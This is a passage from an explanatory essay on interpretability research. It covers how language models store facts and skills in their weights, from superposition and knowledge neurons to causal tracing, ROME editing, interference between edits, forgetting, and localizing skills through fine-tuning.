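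Braun and colleagues turn this idea into three criteria. The components should add up to the network's weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. They argue that a fact such as "The sky is blue" would then correspond to one direction in the network's parameter space, even if it involves neurons in several layers. Setting the parameters to zero along this direction shouldn't change the output on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact. This is still a hypothesis about language models, but it is a clear description of how they could store facts in components.

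### Whether a component is part of the network

A sceptic could say that the network contains only weights, and that a component is just a researcher's way of describing them.

The objection that a component touches every weight isn't very persuasive. Each number in a digital recording of a violin and a piano is the sum of a contribution from each instrument. Removing the violin changes nearly all of the numbers and leaves the piano. The violin is part of the recording, though no stretch of the file contains only the violin.

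The split's dependence on the inputs is more worrying. Infinitely many pairs of recordings add up to the same file, and the violin and the piano are the right pair because of how someone made the recording. A network's weights also have a history. Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can produce the associative memory above under a simple loss. If the weights start at zero, each component is exactly what one fact contributed during that step. Longer training mixes the contributions, as in McClelland and Rumelhart's model of memory, so history can't always identify the parts.

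In a trained network, however, the researcher doesn't choose the keys. The earlier layers turn text into the activations that reach W, and their weights persist just as W's do. So the rest of the network and the text it processes may determine how W splits into components, even though W alone does not. A component is then a bit like a word in a string of letters without spaces. "Nowhere" can be split into "no where" or "now here", and the rest of the sentence usually determines which is right.

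There is also a reason to prefer components to individual weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible matrix M to a model's word embeddings (the activations it starts from) and apply the inverse of M to the weights that read them. Every coordinate changes, but the model remains identical in what it does. In the example with Paris and Berlin, we can choose coordinates in which the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix that gives the same outputs is then

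$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column of the matrix is now twice the value for Paris, and the second is twice the value for Berlin. The facts used to share every weight, but now each has its own column and they share none. Both components were present throughout and had the same effects.

Changing coordinates can't give every fact its own column when there are more facts than dimensions. It also doesn't work on the side of a matrix where neurons apply a nonlinear function, because that function fixes the coordinates. But for some matrices, whether a fact has weights to itself depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A component that the network's own inputs activate separately seems at least as good a candidate for a part of the network as a set of weights does.

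### Facts in a small transformer

These examples leave out the nonlinear function of a real MLP, which might entangle the contributions. Nichani and colleagues show that it can do the opposite. In outline, their MLP memory has a first matrix of random weights, which holds no facts, followed by a nonlinear function and a second matrix. The second matrix is again a sum with one term for each fact. The output is approximately

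$$F(v)\approx\sum_i u_i\,(v_i\cdot v)^k$$

where the power k depends on the design. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 between two keys causes interference of only 0.001. The nonlinear function therefore makes it easier to delete one fact without disturbing the others. Nichani and colleagues also trained small linear and MLP memories, and the number of facts these could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew with the number of parameters as predicted.

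They then studied a transformer with one layer. In their task, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and must give the right answer. They proved that such a model can store every fact if either its attention heads or its MLP has roughly as many parameters as there are facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The two designs divide up the facts differently. In the MLP version, the attention heads add the directions for France and capital, and the MLP maps this sum to Paris. In the version without an MLP, "France" raises the scores of all the answers associated with France, while "capital" raises the scores of all capitals. Paris scores highest because it is the only answer whose score both words raise. If we subtracted the component that links France to Paris, the second version would still raise the scores of all capitals,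 but it would no longer score Paris above the others.

Nichani and colleagues found something similar during training in a simplified version of the model. At one stage, the model had learned the relations but not yet the subjects, so if asked for the capital of France, it would give the capital of a random country. A network can therefore gain or lose separate parts of what people would call one fact.

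When Nichani and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of facts, attention parameters could largely substitute for MLP parameters. So the task doesn't require facts to be stored in MLPs, and a finding that a particular model stores them there would be specific to that model. The researchers leave open whether large language models use memories like these at all.

### How many parameters a fact needs

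Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge transformers can store. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must contain to recall them as accurately as it did. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about two bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and GPT-2 models stored about one after 100 exposures. Even models with no MLP layers came close to two bits after 1,000 exposures, which fits the theoretical result that attention heads can store facts too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the two-bit figure alongside a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

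The birth dates in the experiment had 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years. That makes 67,200 possible dates, so specifying one takes 16 bits, or eight parameters at two bits per parameter. A column of weights in a model as wide as the smallest GPT-2 contains 768 numbers, so giving each date its own column would use almost a hundred times as many parameters as the models needed.

So a model that stores facts this efficiently can't store them the way the pentagon stores features. It could in principle still store each date in its own set of eight weights, because capacity is an average and doesn't determine where each fact is stored. For example, the memory with 10,000 facts has an average of 100 weights per fact, but each fact uses all one million weights.

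It's also unclear how close ordinary language models are to this limit. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. Facts don't have to share weights as much in a model with a lot of spare capacity, but training may still make them share.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models had only 1.3 times their capacity. A network can therefore store facts efficiently without every fact depending on most of the network.

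### Computing in superposition

Besides looking things up, layers have to compute new features from old ones, such as "is in France and is a capital" from two separate features. Researchers call this computation in superposition when a layer can do it for more features than it has neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing features takes far more neurons than representing them. If only a few features are present at once, a layer can represent m of them with a number of neurons proportional to log m. But to compute m features of certain types, it needs a number of neurons proportional to at least

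$$\sqrt{m\log m}$$

and a number of bits in its parameters proportional to at least m log m.

The proof relies on counting. Suppose one network design must be able to put m features into any order, depending on its weights. There are m! orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights of eight bits each. A square matrix with that many weights would connect two layers of about 1,500 neurons each. So a layer might compute hundreds of times more features than it has neurons, but the number of features it computes can't grow exponentially with its width, although the number it represents can.

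*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* stresses that this bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A single function may need much less. This suggests a difference between facts and skills. Nothing about a person's name determines their birth date, so a model has to store each pairing. Matching brackets follows one rule for strings of any length, so it may need few parameters compared with the number of cases it covers.

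Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the bound. To compute "A and B", they assign this output a random set of neurons. A and B each add 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias subtracts 1 from every neuron. The ReLU then leaves the neurons at 1 if both features are present and at 0 otherwise. Other outputs use sets that partly overlap this one, and further steps remove the resulting interference.

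This design begins with large matrices in which each output has its own columns. Adler and Shavit multiply these together to get smaller matrices, and the finished network contains only the smaller ones. Someone who inspected only the finished network would find weights that serve many outputs at once, even though the design gave each output its own columns. The guarantees hold for on-or-off features when only a few are present, and the resources needed grow exponentially with the number present.

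It is harder to show that training produces such computation. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute a simple nonlinear function of each of 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure it was the same as computation in superposition.

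Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The connection that carried the network's input past the neurons to the output also mixed the features slightly. In effect, the network had to learn the intended functions plus a linear mixture of the inputs, and its advantage came from the mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network did no better than one that ignores half the features. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage when they continued training it without the mixing. They included "probably" in the title because they didn't fully work out the mechanism.

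The task can still produce computation in superposition if training penalizes errors differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the extra connection and trained the network to reduce the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. With squares, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. With fourth powers, it adds four times as much as the four smaller errors combined, so ignoring half of the features completely is no longer worthwhile.

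The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that computes half of them perfectly. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then moved the activations that one feature had produced to the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons. In every case, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature. This is good evidence that the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

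The features in this network share neurons, but each has its own weights. The input and the output each have a separate number for every feature, so each feature has its own 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights, as in the pentagon. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version in which the features are random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so that they all share the weights that read from it, and training produced the same solution.

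## Experiments that locate and edit facts

A matrix could store thousands of facts in separate components that all use the same weights. Researchers have mostly studied how actual language models store facts by altering parts of them. Switching a part off tests whether the model needs it to recall a fact. Restoring a part's normal activity while the rest of the model works from a scrambled input tests whether that part is enough to recover the fact. Writing a new answer into a part only tests whether it can override the rest of the model.

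### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in the MLPs of BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences. BERT has 12 MLPs with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. The test set contained 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and each type of fact had almost nine wordings on average.

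For each prompt, they gave every neuron a score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation. The integral adds up the changes in P as the activation rises from zero to w̄. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the score equals the drop in P from setting that one neuron to zero.

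They then kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, and discarded those that passed this test for only a few wordings of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the last few layers. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons were also more active for sentences that called Dublin the capital of Ireland than for sentences that merely mentioned both.

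The figure of four neurons per fact is less informative than it seems. Dai and colleagues counted a neuron only if it passed their test on enough different wordings of a fact, and they adjusted that threshold until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. The method would therefore have produced a small number for any model. Also, if the correct answer keeps about 70% of its probability without these neurons, much of what supports it must be elsewhere.

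The neurons also aren't exclusive to one fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none (0.09). With 4.13 neurons for each of 27,738 facts, the average neuron in BERT would have to be a knowledge neuron for about three facts. These results are modest evidence for regional storage and evidence against exclusive storage, because facts that share an active neuron also share its outgoing weights.

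When Dai and colleagues rewrote the outgoing weights of a fact's knowledge neurons to favour a different answer, the new answer became the model's top choice in 34% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never worked. They had more success erasing a whole type of fact. For places of birth, they set the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. The model's perplexity, which is higher when its predictions are worse, rose by 107% for places of birth and by only 1% for other types of fact. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. These results come closer to showing functional discreteness for a type of fact than for a single fact.

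### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts the next token. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
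2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the clean run.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activations carry something the answer depends on.

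Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

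Restored activations might contain the answer, or they might only identify the subject as the Space Needle for later layers to use. To test which, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at that token fixed to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. So the MLPs in between seem to turn information about the subject into something closer to the answer. This is good evidence for regional storage on average, though individual facts could still be in different places.

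### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test whether these MLPs store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP as an associative memory, with the activations of the MLP's neurons as keys and its outputs as values. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the last token. This average is the key, k.
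2. It searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". This is the new value, v.
3. It adds a rank-one component to the matrix W so that the key produces the new value.

The new matrix is

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The formula uses the matrix C, which summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, to protect other facts. As with deleting a capital from the small memory, this works perfectly only if the edited key isn't a combination of the others. Otherwise, the formula makes the total squared change as small as possible.

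Meng and colleagues tested several methods on 7,500 false statements. They checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it did so for reworded prompts, and whether it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
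| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Knowledge neurons | 29% | 28% | 73% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME often changed more than a single phrase. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician". Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there.

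The edited fact has component storage, because ROME adds one component for it, and subtracting that component restores the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the component's rank-one form can reveal which layer was edited. But this only shows how ROME stored the new fact. ROME replaces the layer's entire output for the Space Needle, without looking for a component that encodes its location in Seattle.

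GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the key for the Space Needle is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about its location or its height. The layer therefore has to provide all its facts about the Space Needle through a single output. If the layer works like an associative memory, each item it stores may be a subject rather than a single fact.

### Overriding a fact without finding it

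If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and a related method successfully edit, with some appearing to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

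Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

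ROME alone may not be a fair test, because its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

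An edit can override a fact because the layers of a transformer add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose that layers 16 to 20 together give "Seattle" a score of 5, and that an edit to layer 6 leads to a score of 12 for "Paris". The model will output "Paris", even though the weights that favoured "Seattle" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact.

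This doesn't refute regional storage. Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where the model carries information, and that the best place to edit is a separate question. A successful edit outside the traced region isn't evidence against storage in that region, since the edit may be overriding what is stored there. Their erasure experiment doesn't settle where the original fact is, because any change that makes the correct answer unlikely counts as success. A new component that suppresses "Seattle" would do that without deleting anything. In practice, people often edit without locating anything first. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements at a software library's default layer, without tracing.

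A model may also use several mechanisms to recall one fact. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that, for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms make contributions to the correct answer that add up. This would explain why removing a few neurons often weakens an answer without changing it. Each mechanism could still have its own location, but researchers who found only one would have found only part of the fact.

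### Facts or patterns of words

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Dai and colleagues' method to look for grammar instead of facts. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made words like "several" less likely, although the search used only those four words. So the method locates rules of grammar about as well as it locates facts.

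But zeroing these neurons changed which word the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases in four sets of test sentences. It also made the model less likely to predict "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but isn't plural itself. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

Niu and colleagues make a similar case against ROME. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still completed a prompt about Ottawa by calling it the capital of Canada. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits carried over to reworded prompts about 90% of the time but to simple inferences only about 50% of the time. For example, a model edited to say that someone studied at Harvard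 instead of Trinity College should also say that they studied in Boston instead of Dublin.

These failures are a good reason not to say that an edited model believes Rome is the capital of Canada. They are weaker evidence about how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues had warned that ROME's edits work in one direction, and that changing the reversed statement requires a second edit. The model may have one item that leads from Canada to Ottawa and another that leads from Ottawa to Canada. If so, what people call one fact is at least two items that can change independently, and storage would be functionally discrete at a smaller scale than whole facts.

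### Memorized examples across layers

It is hard to know which facts a model had to store and which it could work out. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* by training image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had random wrong labels. A network can learn to label a particular picture of a cat as a truck only by memorizing that example. Earlier studies had suggested that networks memorize such examples in their last few layers.

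Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. In most cases, the network again gave almost 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have kept enough information about these images. The same happened when they reset the last few layers, so those layers can't be the only place where the network stores the wrong labels.

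In another experiment, they removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its label for a given image. In convolutional layers, they counted a whole channel, which applies the same detector across the image, as one neuron. They had to remove 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were spread over several layers in both cases, and those for mislabelled images usually mattered less to the network's accuracy on other images.

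These results support regional storage if a region can be a scattered set of neurons, but not if it has to be one layer or a few neighbouring layers. They don't show exclusive storage. The search favoured neurons that mattered for the image being tested and not for others, so some of the selectivity comes from the method. Wrong labels could also be easier to flip simply because the network predicts them by a narrower margin, since a picture of a cat labelled as a truck still looks like the other cats.

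Language models may differ, but researchers don't agree on which of their layers memorize either. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained transformers to memorize wrong labels in 12 language tasks and found that which layers memorized them depended on the task.

### An attempt to read facts from neurons

Researchers may know which layers recall a set of facts without knowing how those layers do it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to work out neuron by neuron how models store facts in superposition. They chose the narrow task of naming the sport an athlete plays and reduced it to five MLP layers from a trained language model, which turned the tokens of an athlete's name into a representation of the sport. These layers gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

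This supports regional storage for a whole family of facts, since five layers are enough for most of the lookup. The team ruled out some simple explanations of how the neurons combine to produce the answers, but mostly failed in its larger aim of finding a satisfying one.

The failure is some evidence against single-unit storage, because a neuron devoted to each athlete should have been easier to find. It is weaker evidence about component storage. Athletes' sports, like birth dates, mostly have to be stored one by one, so there may be no general rule to discover, but the stored items could still be separate components, each spread over many neurons. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, 2025) construct MLPs that store facts instead of analyzing trained ones, and they still describe the mechanisms of fact storage in language models as unclear.

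### Why edits damage other facts

ROME makes one edit at a time, and edits interfere with each other when someone makes many in a row. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive how much. If an edit changes the output for key i by δᵢ, it changes the output for another key j by a fraction p of that amount:

$$p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

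After n edits, the total interference with an original fact is

$$\Delta_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i$$

The small memory for capitals shows how this works. When it stores only France and Germany, p is zero, so an edit to one country doesn't affect the other. Adding Italy, whose key overlaps both, gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The key for France is (1, 1), so C⁻¹k is (0.25, 0.5). An edit to France now changes the output for Germany by −1/3 of the change intended for France, and the output for Italy by 0.47 of it. If someone then edits Germany, that edit changes the new output for France. Earlier edits degrade more than later ones because more edits follow them.

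Hu and colleagues measured p, the overlap between pairs of subjects, for 128 subjects in every layer of 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some overlap, and a few pairs overlapped strongly. Larger models within a family generally had less overlap. A typical single edit should therefore disturb most other facts very little, so facts behave almost as if they were stored separately, although some pairs are hard to change independently.

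Their most striking pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, for whom p was 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. Editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer made the model give French as Bukovsky's native language too. The pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a p of 1.00. Similar spelling seems a likelier explanation than closeness in meaning, which Hu and colleagues suggest. The key comes from the last token of the name, which has been combined very little with the earlier tokens by the first layer, so two names that end in the same token may get almost the same key.

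Interference grows as edits accumulate. If each edit disturbs a fact by 1% of the size of a typical edit, 100 edits disturb it by about 10% when the disturbances point in random directions, and by 100% when they all point the same way. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers, made models unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. The damage depends on the method and on how much the keys overlap, so this result isn't a limit on editing in general.

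Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason for these failures, but the overlap they measure isn't quite the superposition of the toy models, in which features outnumber dimensions. The capitals example has two dimensions and can be described with two features at right angles, one for France and one for Germany, with Italy as a mixture of the two. Editing France still disturbs Italy, so ordinary mixtures of features are enough to cause interference. Damage from edits therefore isn't proof of superposition, though superposition probably makes the damage worse.

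### Forgetting during further training

Ordinary training can also damage what a network has learned. A network that learns a second task often loses much of its ability on the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this partly by features competing for capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it.

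Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a capacity of 1. If further training rotates the second direction to (0.6, 0.8), the features overlap, and the capacity of both falls to 0.74. If training also halves the length of the second direction, its capacity falls to 0.41, while that of the first rises to 0.92. Masip and colleagues call this shortening "fading". In both cases, a weighted sum can no longer recover the weakened feature as cleanly, and later layers can't undo the loss.

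A network can also fail at an old task even when its features have lost no capacity. Suppose training turns the directions of two features by 90 degrees, from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The features are still at right angles, but a later layer that reads the first feature along (1, 0) now gets nothing from it and picks up the second feature instead. Adjusting the later layer would restore the old ability, so a network that stops giving an answer may still hold the information behind it.

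Masip and colleagues work out when each feature changes in a toy model that reads features with a direction w and adds up the results. In one step of training on a new task, the direction φ of feature i changes on average by

$$\Delta\phi_i=-\eta\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j S_{ij}-\beta_i\Big)w$$

Here η is the step size, γⱼ is how strongly w reads feature j, Sᵢⱼ measures how much features i and j occur together, and βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new answers. If feature i never occurs in the new task, Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are both zero, so its direction doesn't change. The worst case is a feature that counts towards an answer in the old task and against it in the new one. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can make even unused features fade.

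The protection of unused features would be a form of functional discreteness, but it partly reflects how the toy model works. Training adjusts each feature's direction separately because every feature has its own numbers, like the columns in the pentagon model. In a deep network, weights in earlier layers produce these directions, and many features may depend on the same weights. Learning one feature can then change the direction of another that never occurs in the new task. Similarly, Masip and colleagues expect depth to make forgetting worse because a change in any earlier layer can alter the features that later layers build from it.

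## Skills and dispositions, and training that confines them to chosen weights

Most editing experiments concern single facts. Skills and dispositions could be easier or harder to separate. A skill such as closing brackets may need fewer parameters than a large collection of facts. But a procedure that a model uses constantly, or a disposition such as politeness, has more chances to become entangled with everything else the model does.

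### Weights that serve many inputs and weights that serve few

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to separate the parts of a model's weights that serve many inputs from those that serve few. They use the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's errors grow as its weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

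When a model has memorized a passage word for word, a small change to the weights involved can cause errors in its recitation, so the loss on that passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space. These directions differ from one passage to the next. Suppose that each of 100 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the others, and that all 100 also rely on one shared direction with a curvature of 2. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.5, while the shared direction has a curvature of 2. Directions with low average curvature should therefore be ones that matter to few inputs.

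Calculating the curvature exactly would take far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, they record the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output, which show how a change in the output would affect the loss. From these they calculate reading directions v, all at right angles to each other, and writing directions u, also at right angles. They then write the matrix as a sum over all pairs of directions:

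$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature}_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Here μ is the average squared activation along a reading direction, and λ is the average squared gradient along a writing direction. A component has high curvature if inputs often activate it strongly and the loss is sensitive to its output. There are as many components as weights, so the method describes the matrix in new coordinates. Setting one of these coordinates to zero usually changes every weight a little.

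Merullo and colleagues applied this method to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They edited two of the MLP's matrices in each of three later layers, keeping enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total curvature and removing the rest. The share of a set of memorized passages that the model could continue for 48 tokens without a mistake fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact recitation of famous historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

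A rival method uses examples of memorized text to choose which individual weights to switch off. It did almost as well on the passages (6%) but left 60% of the quotations intact. This could mean that components are a better unit than single weights for removing memorized text. But the rival method was trained to remove particular examples, which may be why it didn't carry over to others.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

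| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions that require recalling a fact | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Part of this pattern follows from the method. Components with low curvature have little effect on the average loss, so removing them was bound to spare the tasks the model does most often, but the method doesn't determine which tasks those are. The most informative comparison is between the two types of question, because they differ mainly in where the answer has to come from. The edited model could still find an answer in a text, but it was noticeably worse at recalling one from its weights.

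The result for logic is harder to interpret. A model can get about half of all true-or-false problems right by guessing, but it is very unlikely to recite 48 tokens by luck, so its logic score has less room to fall than its recitation score.

The edit barely changed the model's accuracy on some of the most common types of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but reduced it by 78% on the chief executives of companies. Arithmetic is a skill, but the edit affected it more like the rarer facts. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The edited model reasoned in exactly the same words as the original but added the three numbers up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorized sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks need. Either way, how widely a model uses a component seems to be a better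 guide to whether it can be removed than whether it supports facts or skills.

They also tested an image classifier trained on data in which 10% of the images had random labels. As in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, this makes it clear what the network had to memorize. Before the edit, the network gave 82% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Afterwards, it gave 3.5% of them their wrong labels and 67% their true ones. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

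This is good evidence that memorized content can be removed while general abilities remain. But the edit removes memorized content in bulk, so it doesn't show that one rare fact can be removed while another is kept, or that rare facts would survive without the widely used components. A model may well need the same general components to process a question about a chief executive and to solve a logic puzzle.

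### A few thousand parameters for a skill

An earlier approach to locating skills starts from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Comparing the weights before and after shows exactly what the training changed. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how much of this change a new skill needs. They copied some of the fine-tuned values into the original model and left its other parameters alone:

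$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}$$

The list γ has a 1 for each parameter to copy and a 0 for each other parameter, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a γ with very few ones that still gave good results on the task.

The experiments used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Grafting fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01% of the total, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On one set of film reviews, the grafted model was right 92.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%. The parameters that had changed most during fine-tuning did much worse than the ones the search found, so a large change isn't a reliable sign that a parameter matters.

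When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once, the sets of weights for different tasks hardly overlapped. Copying one task's set mostly improved that task and a few similar ones. Copying the sets for several tasks together kept around 70% of the improvement on those tasks. These results look a lot like each skill being stored in its own weights.

However, the result depended on the training method. They had mostly used a simple form of gradient descent. With AdamW, a popular alternative, a model fine-tuned on one task had no small set of parameters that worked well, unless the training also penalized changes to the parameters. Small sets did appear with AdamW when the model learned several tasks at once. The search also shows only that a small set is enough to reproduce a skill. The fine-tuned model may rely on many other changes.

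More importantly, the skill also depends on parameters outside those 8,500. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the parameters outside the chosen set to zero, instead of to their original values, the model could no longer do the task, even when the set contained 90% of all parameters. The few copied values supply the change that makes the model able to do the task, but they work only in combination with tens of millions of others, which already contain what RoBERTa learned about English before fine-tuning.

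Later researchers, including Han and colleagues in 2026, have looked for skills in models without comparing the models to earlier versions. But their study separates only families of tasks, whereas the sets for RoBERTa separate individual tasks.

### Small changes that produce a disposition

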